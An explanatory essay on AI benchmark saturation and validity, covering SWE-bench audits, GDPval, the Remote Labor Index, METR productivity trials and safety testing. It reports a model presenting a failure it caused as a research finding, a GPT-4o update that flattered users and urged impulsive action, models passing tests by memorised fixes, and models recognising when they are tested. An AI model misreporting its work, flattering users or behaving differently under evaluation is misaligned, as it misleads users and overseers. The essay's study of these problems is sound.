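H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone reads the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. A complete arithmetic problem removes all of it, so the ceiling is 1. A vague request to fix some code has a lower ceiling, but the user can raise it by supplying the missing details. No amount of detail can raise the ceiling to 1 for a request for a moving poem, because readers disagree about what is moving.

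The benchmark scores fit this theory, but inconsistent graders, wrong answer keys or a shared weakness of current models would produce the same plateau. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to a limit of current models and don't think the benchmark has stopped being informative. Someone has to read the tasks to find out why scores have stopped rising.

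### The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it slowed, and published the results on February 23, 2026. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required a particular detail of the code that the description didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for functions that nobody had asked for, and the remaining seven had other problems. All 82 had passed OpenAI's original review in 2024.

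One faulty task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for its diagrams to show the types programmers have declared for their variables. The hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the human programmer happened to create for the fix, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. In a task from sympy, the original change repaired three bugs in one function, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

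If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models seemed to have less than three points left to gain.

Later models scored above that ceiling. According to Morph, Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for its Claude Fable 5, which is 475 of the 500 tasks. The model must therefore have solved at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty. OpenAI had called these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but many were evidently only difficult. A model can sometimes solve such a task by inferring the name of a missing function from the surrounding code, or it may reproduce the fix from its training data.

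The scores below the top five suggest that the faulty tasks limited most models' scores. In Morph's list, five Anthropic models score between 85.2% and 95.0%. The next ten models, from eight developers, score between 80.0% and 80.9%, just under the implied ceiling. The five leaders may be better at guessing what the tests require, may have memorized more of the fixes, or may have run in a better harness.

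With these newer scores, the saturation index for the top five on SWE-bench Verified is about 0.29, down from 0.94 in the earlier example, which means their scores are now further apart. But the index doesn't distinguish gaps due to programming skill from gaps due to memorization, so a low value isn't a reason to start trusting the benchmark again.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In the same February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI had released Pro in September 2025 because leading models already scored highly on Verified. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says the public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would deter developers from training on the code. The Center for AI Safety also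 moved its public dashboard to Pro as developers were shifting away from Verified.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later. It had run software over the descriptions, tests and past attempts for the 731 public tasks, and the software flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents with access to the project's code then examined each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 faulty, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five experienced engineers read each of the 286 and judged 249 faulty, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

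Both reviews covered only the tasks the software had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. On the other hand, the engineers could consult the software's analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one clearly faulty task, in which the instructions for a change to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

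### How a model can score above the ceiling

If 30% of the tasks are broken, any model that scores above 70% must have passed some of them. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The following calculation shows the fewest broken tasks that model could have passed, assuming it also passed every sound one.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | 200 | 249 |
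| Sound tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Sound tasks plus those whose main fault was a lenient test | 561 (76.7%) | 551 (75.4%) |
| Fewest faulty tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 56 | 105 |

This can happen mainly because "broken" includes faults with opposite effects. Overly strict tests reject good code, while overly lenient ones accept incomplete code and so make a task easier. The agents considered lenience the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75 or 77%.

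That leaves at least 26 passes to explain by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'. A model might pass a strict test by using two spaces, either by luck or because nearby code does. Some agents could also copy the fix from the project history in the test's containers, and some models may have memorised it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's Pro score.

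Scores have risen further since the audit. Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, again from the developer's own testing. If that run used the original 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 that OpenAI's agents flagged as broken. The share of faulty tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict the maximum score, but it does give good reason to doubt what a high score means.

### Audits by outsiders

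Outsiders had found many of these problems before OpenAI did. Soon after OpenAI recommended Pro in February, an independent programmer who had reviewed 100 random tasks objected that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature.

In May, Datacurve measured how often Pro's graders made mistakes. It had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks three times each, then asked an AI judge whether the resulting code solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The figures for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve had an interest in that comparison, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but OpenAI's larger audit later found the same kinds of fault.

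If those error rates applied equally to every model, a perfect programmer would score 76% on Pro, and one who solved nothing would score 8.5%. A model that scores 80.3% must pass more of the strict tests, or more of the lenient ones, than the models in Datacurve's sample did. The errors may change the ranking as well as the scores, because they favour models that guess or remember what the tests require.

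Users have continued to report faults on Scale AI's public code page. Morph describes a report from August 2026 about Navidrome, a music server. The task's description requires a function to return an empty value, but the test passes only if the function returns "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Another report concerns a 60-second time limit in one version of the testing software. If a project's tests took longer, the software recorded a failure without showing an error, even if the agent's code was correct.

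### The dispute over OpenAI's retraction

The retraction, dated July 8, 2026, came at a convenient time for OpenAI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model that same week. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, had just passed GPT-5.5 on Pro, by 64.7% to 58.6% in Morph's list of developers' own results. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese summary of comments on X, describes complaints that OpenAI had rejected the benchmark right after being overtaken.

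Losing to Grok does not convincingly explain why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. GPT-5.5 was already well behind, since the best score mentioned in the audit was 80.3%, far above both models. Outsiders had reported similar faults months earlier, and OpenAI had given up its own SWE-bench Verified for much the same reasons. Still, OpenAI could choose when to publish the audit, and it lost little by abandoning a benchmark on which its models trailed.

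Ganhotra raises the more serious objection that OpenAI published the overall results of both audits but not its verdict on each task. Other people can't recalculate the scores with the faulty tasks removed, or check whether those tasks hurt OpenAI's models more than its rivals'.

Replacing Pro helped OpenAI on at least one ranking. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Artificial Analysis' version of Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Artificial Analysis made the change before OpenAI published its audit.

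Scale AI does not seem to have answered the audit publicly. It released a second version of Pro on September 22, with 642 validated public tasks, according to Morph. That is 89 fewer than in the first version, while OpenAI's two reviews had flagged 200 and 249 tasks. Unless Scale AI added new tasks, it must have kept more than a hundred of the flagged ones, either because it repaired them or because it disagreed with OpenAI.

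All three versions of SWE-bench, from academics, OpenAI and Scale AI, had faulty tasks. Their shared method is a more likely cause than any one builder's motives. Each version grades every solution with tests that a project's programmers wrote for one particular change.

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE already works this way. Epoch AI describes 113 original tasks, with handwritten graders that check what the code does without requiring a particular implementation. But 113 tasks is a small test. Two models that would each solve about 75% of such tasks could score up to about 11 points apart by chance, just because of which tasks were chosen. Careful task writing is expensive, so builders with limited money may have to choose between making tasks with fewer faults and making enough tasks to tell similar models apart.

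Developers can also switch to tests that nobody else can see. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that the announcement gave no information about the tasks or how OpenAI had checked them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the benchmark is better than SWE-Bench Pro.

### Useful lives compared

The table below gives approximate histories for eight well-known benchmarks. GDPval scores are the share of a model's work that graders rated at least as good as a human expert's, and the other scores are the share of tasks solved.

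| Benchmark | Kind of builder | Released | Early best score | Later best score | What reduced its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Developer (OpenAI) | July 2021 | 28.8% | Over 90% by 2024 | Near-perfect scores and public answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developer (OpenAI), from university material | August 2024 | 33.2% | 95.0% (September 2026) | Faulty tests and memorised fixes; OpenAI dropped it after 18 months |
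| GDPval | Developer (OpenAI) | September 2025 | 47.6% | 70.9% (December 2025) | No retirement so far |
| MMLU | University | September 2020 | 43.9% | Over 90% | Top scores close together; many new models' reports omit it |
| GPQA Diamond | University | November 2023 | 38.8% | 87.7% (2025) | Top scores close together, but developers still report it |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Researcher at Google, later a nonprofit | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 87.5% (December 2024) | Reasoning models ended a long plateau; harder versions followed |
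| Humanity's Last Exam | Nonprofit and data company | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | Its makers have issued a refined version |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Data company (Scale AI) | September 2025 | 23.3% | 89.9% in a developer's run, 61.5% in Scale AI's (September 2026) | Faulty tasks; OpenAI withdrew its support after less than ten months |

Some of the later scores are old, and current models may well do better. The score for Humanity's Last Exam is recent and comes from Anthropic's own test of Claude Fable 5.2. Experts wrote that benchmark's very hard questions, which cover many academic fields, for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its index in Akhtar and colleagues' data was only 0.22, because the top five models' scores were 11.4 points apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, the benchmark's refined version with 1,000 questions, when Artificial Analysis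 tested it in October 2026.

Benchmarks seem to be staying informative for less time. HumanEval lasted about three years, SWE-bench Verified 18 months and SWE-Bench Pro less than ten months. Newer benchmarks face models that improve faster, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the type of builder affects how long a benchmark lasts. HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, the two developer-built benchmarks that have lost their value, came out three years apart, and their useful lives differ as much as those of benchmarks from different types of builder. GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam are still in use, so nobody knows yet how long they will last.

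The benchmarks' end dates aren't comparable either, because OpenAI announced when it stopped supporting Verified and Pro, whereas developers gradually stopped mentioning MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and warns that developers may drop a benchmark because of cost or marketing as well as saturation. Missing scores also make it harder to date a benchmark's end. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but found scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. It had MMLU scores for 77% of the models and SWE-bench Verified scores for 21%.

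The table supports two modest conclusions. First, developers and independent groups have each built at least one benchmark that lost much of its value, for different reasons. Second, developers strongly influence when people stop using an independent benchmark, because they choose which scores to publish when they launch a model and others tend to follow.

### Uses for a saturated benchmark

Some researchers think the field retires benchmarks too quickly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes this case with CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. When several agents get nearly everything right, a buyer can still compare their cost, speed and reliability on the same tasks. The researchers also wrote 19 new tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science to see whether high accuracy carried over to other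 fields.

Records of how models solved old tasks may also remain informative after the scores stop being so. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated saturation with past models. It used only tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only the new models' correct solutions, so every model had a perfect score. An AI judge then compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well each new model would do on harder tasks.

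Across 16 models, the prediction error was about a fifth that of a simple baseline. The baseline was weak, though, because it assumed each new model would only match the previous half-year's average. A baseline that assumed a normal amount of progress would have been a fairer comparison.

The method also works better for people who can read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made the method's errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers could therefore learn more from an old benchmark than independent testers, who often can't see that reasoning.

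The method was least reliable when models changed most. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten historical tests. Judgments calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way.

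## Benchmark scores and results in real work

A model that solves 80% of the tasks in a sound benchmark may not be able to do 80% of a job. The builder may have chosen tasks that suit models better than the rest of the job does. The instructions may include facts that a worker would normally have to find. An automated grader may accept work that a customer would send back. The score also leaves out the time someone has to spend checking and repairing the output.

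### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is useful for studying automatic grading because its bugs come from real projects whose maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official code. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other submission. Epoch AI had run the models that wrote the patches.

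The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, since AI code has recognisable patterns and the human fixes were already part of the projects.

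The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. On average they judged these fixes to be 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of the rejections probably reflected a reviewer's taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. The correction raises the merge rate to about 31%. METR estimates the remaining gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, and concludes that roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

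The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be large at either extreme, at about 18 or 30 points.

Some rejected patches were just untidy, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on a similar number of tasks (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 when success meant passing the tests, but 2 minutes and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

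METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also fix many of the problems with style. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but this mostly disappeared when it counted only models that had been the best of their time.

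METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches from 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Since OpenAI found many overly strict tests in the same benchmark, the assumption may exaggerate the gap somewhat.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Acceptable code saves time only if getting it from a model is quicker than writing it. The best-known experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest, because it used the tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without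 AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% time reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI in particular. They weren't bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

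Missing context and the effort of using the AI's output both seem to have contributed to the slowdown. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and participants, who had worked on them for an average of five years, said the models didn't know the unwritten rules. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well have saved time on a small new project or for someone new to the code.

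METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), according to METR (2026). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One participant avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the true saving was larger than its estimates.

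### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In the autumn of 2025, two benchmarks covering many kinds of paid work besides programming appeared within weeks of each other, with seemingly contradictory results. Results on OpenAI's GDPval suggested that the best models were close to matching professionals, while those on the independent Remote Labor Index (RLI) suggested that they could complete almost no freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the RLI, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results.

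| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Source | Written by professionals, based on their own work | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers on Upwork |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, videos, audio and 3D models |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 (public tasks) | $200 |
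| Information given | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Grading | Professionals compare the model's work with a human's | Three trained reviewers ask whether a reasonable client would accept it in place of the human's |
| First best score | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest score found | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

GDPval and RLI scores are both the share of tasks on which the model's work was at least as good as the human's. Manus is a commercial agent that can run other companies' models. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on RLI.

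The latest scores come from different months, so they aren't directly comparable. The 74% comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. At that time, the best RLI score was about 4%. Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval tasks, but its version uses an AI judge to compare models with each other and leaves out the human's work, so it can rank newer models but can't update the 74%.

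The rise in RLI scores since then reflects both better models and a better harness. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $30 in the original setup, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The Decoder reports that reviewers could assess only 218 of the model's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well above second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%.

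### Why the scores are so far apart

The type of work probably explains most of the gap. RLI's builders left out jobs such as back-end programming because reviewers had to be able to inspect the results in a web browser, and many of the remaining projects were visual. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing. The few RLI projects that the first agents completed included reports, code for interactive charts, and some image and audio work. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Reviewers judged 45.6% of the agents' work to be of poor quality and found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of it.

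Task length may be another explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that took people longer, but their success rate on RLI did not fall as human time rose. They still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, while the newer models could finish in minutes some coding and art projects that take people hours.

The first RLI runs also had a weak harness. Agents had an hour per project and little suitable software, according to Brand and Burnham. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75% after the builders improved the setup, so the weak harness explains little of the original difference.

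GDPval's standard wasn't obviously easier, either. OpenAI had other professionals review a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 lost to the human, and they rated its work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of them. Their most common verdict was that the work was usable but not as good as the human's. If the sample was typical, GPT-5's work was usable on about 80% of tasks, even though it matched or beat the human on only 39%.

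RLI may have been stricter in checking its own results. It audited every piece of AI work that reviewers had accepted, which could lower a score but never raise it. It also reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

Both benchmarks give the model everything it needs, so missing context doesn't explain the gap. But this limits how well they represent a job, because neither measures the work an employee does to find out what the boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data. RLI excludes projects that require conversation with the client.

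### The builders' interests

OpenAI sells AI to businesses, so it benefits if people believe that models can do professional work. Claude's first place is evidence against a bias toward OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI could also profit from a test on which every leading model looks nearly as good as a professional. OpenAI chose occupations in which it classed at least 60% of the work as digital, and wrote precise instructions for self-contained tasks. These choices are sensible for a first version, but they favour models.

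Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety also have interests in the results. Scale AI sells training data and human evaluation, and low scores suggest that developers need more of both. The Center for AI Safety campaigns on the risks of AI, which could give it a reason to emphasise either how weak models are at a job or how fast they are improving. It has published both a score near zero and a sixfold increase in less than a year.

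No one yet knows how many points of the gap come from these interests, because they would mainly affect which tasks were chosen. A direct test would be for RLI's reviewers to grade GDPval work and GDPval's professionals to grade RLI projects. If the scores hardly changed, that would rule out favourable grading but not a favourable choice of tasks.

A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the data company Mercor, fell in between. It covers banking, consulting and law, and the best score on it in February 2026 was 30%. Its tasks take only about two hours, but Mercor deliberately made them harder for models and hid the necessary documents among irrelevant ones. The low score therefore reflects how Mercor selected its tasks as much as it reflects the work of these professions.

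### An AI judge for freelance work

Human grading is expensive, so RLI tried to automate it with an AI agent that opened both the model's work and the human's in real applications. RLI adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the older models' work, as human graders had, and then used it to grade two new models.

| Model | Human reviewers accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
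| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90) but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. A buyer could use it to choose a model but not to decide how many freelancers to replace.

A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 shows how such errors can happen. The submission included an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it, but a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety argues that judges of this kind share the weaknesses of the agents they grade, since both struggle to operate professional software.

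### The cost of checking

A customer who uses a model must review its work and redo what fails. OpenAI estimated the effect of this for GDPval with a simple formula:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time a professional needs to review its work, H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone, and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39:

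4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional, but OpenAI estimated that a professional who used it would finish only 1.12 times faster than one who worked alone, or 1.39 times faster if they kept asking for new attempts before giving up. With the older GPT-4o, which had a w of 0.125, a single attempt would make the work slower.

By the same formula, if the review time stays the same, a model needs a w of about 28% to save any time. A w of 74% would make the professional 1.8 times faster. Even a perfect model would make them only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend almost two hours on the review. In practice, people may learn to review faster or stop checking a model they trust.

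OpenAI's formula also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, which is roughly 2% of all its work if the sample was typical. An insulting letter to a customer or a wrong diagnosis could do harm that far outweighs the time saved on the other 98%.

### Field evidence from 2026

Freelance platforms offer the most direct check on RLI, because its projects came from one of them. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance work, reports that Upwork told investors in the first quarter of 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts worth $500 or less. The research firm Vollna counted 2.2 million Upwork job postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared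 with 19.1% for the whole market.

These declines began when the best RLI scores were still below 5%. Clients may be replacing freelancers before AI can match a professional's work, perhaps because they need only a cheap, adequate text or poster. Such work wouldn't meet RLI's standard, and the benchmark also contains relatively little of the writing for which demand fell most. But demand for freelancers can fall for other reasons, and none of these figures includes a comparison group that AI didn't affect.

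AI has also created some freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. Both companies have an interest in that finding. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in a year, while the average income from each fell by 13%. The two findings are compatible if AI projects pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier.

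Most 2026 evidence on programming points to much larger gains than METR's trials did, but it is less rigorous. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) typically said that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial had been.

Records of finished code avoid the problem of self-reports. Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. AI models estimated those hours, and the estimates may be wrong. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each researcher's output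 more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a human employee, but a manager would have rejected or returned all of their outputs. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. However, Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

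So far, RLI has been the better guide to whether a model can take over a whole project at professional quality. Epoch also found that agents do much of a project but seldom finish it, although it used different tasks and a small sample of one organisation's work. GDPval was the better guide to where demand would change first, since demand for writing fell early. GDPval's headline score is a poor forecast of time saved, but OpenAI's adjusted estimate did better. The 4% and 18% time savings in METR's second trial correspond to speeds of 1.04 and 1.22 times normal, close to OpenAI's estimate of 1.12 for a single attempt with GPT-5. The match may be partly luck, because the trial covered only programming, had wide margins of error and probably missed the people who gained most. Models have improved a great deal since then, and METR is redesigning the experiment because so many programmers are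 unwilling to work without AI.

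## Safety tests and behavior after release

Predicting real behavior is harder with safety tests than with tests of coding or office work, because many of the failures that safety tests look for are rare. Developers usually choose difficult prompts, which don't resemble ordinary use. A more representative test may be too small to catch a rare failure. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

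### Hard prompts and rare failures

Before each release, OpenAI runs a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the test's error rates don't represent average use. Williams and colleagues published the test results and the actual rates for GPT-5.4, so readers can calculate the difference.

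| Failure | Share of hard prompts failed | Rate in ChatGPT, per 100,000 replies | Test too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 times |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 times |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 times |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 | (test too low) |

Sexual content was the most common of these failures in real use but only the third most common on the test. The test prompts all came from real conversations, but they were unrepresentative because they had been selected for difficulty.

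A random sample of conversations avoids that problem but has to be very large. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and a developer tries 1,000 representative prompts. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995

If a model fails once in every 100,000 conversations, a developer who tests 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would still occur 5,000 times a week.

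Finding no failures in 1,000 representative prompts is also weak evidence of safety. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about 300 per 100,000. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, and 19 were rarer than that.

This is a good reason to use hard prompts. If a prompt is 1,000 times more likely than an ordinary conversation to trigger the failure, 300 such prompts give the same 95% chance of finding it. Hard prompts can show that the failure is possible, but not how many users will encounter it.

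### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests on real users can also fail to predict how a model will behave after release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

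The tests before release had given little warning. The update mostly did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

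None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although suitable benchmarks existed. The *Safetywashing* study had used one in 2024.

The A/B test used real conversations, so unrepresentative prompts can't explain why it missed the problem. It measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So the same bias toward agreeable answers probably affected both the training and the test.

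OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavior problems block a release even when user ratings were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. By 2026 OpenAI's release forecasts also covered whether a model encouraged emotional dependence or reinforced delusional beliefs, two related failures.

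### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could recognise tests better than chance. The best scored 0.714, which means it would rate a test as more test-like than a real conversation about 71% of the time. Leading commercial models are much better at this.

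Researchers can also read a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test." *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats these remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. It treats asking the model directly whether it is being tested as closer to an upper bound, because a model may be able to spot a test when asked but not think about it otherwise.

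In a third method, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell tests from real use by the model's internal activity. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until the models identified tests less accurately than chance, but the probes still separated tests from real use almost perfectly. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about the test that its answers don't reveal.

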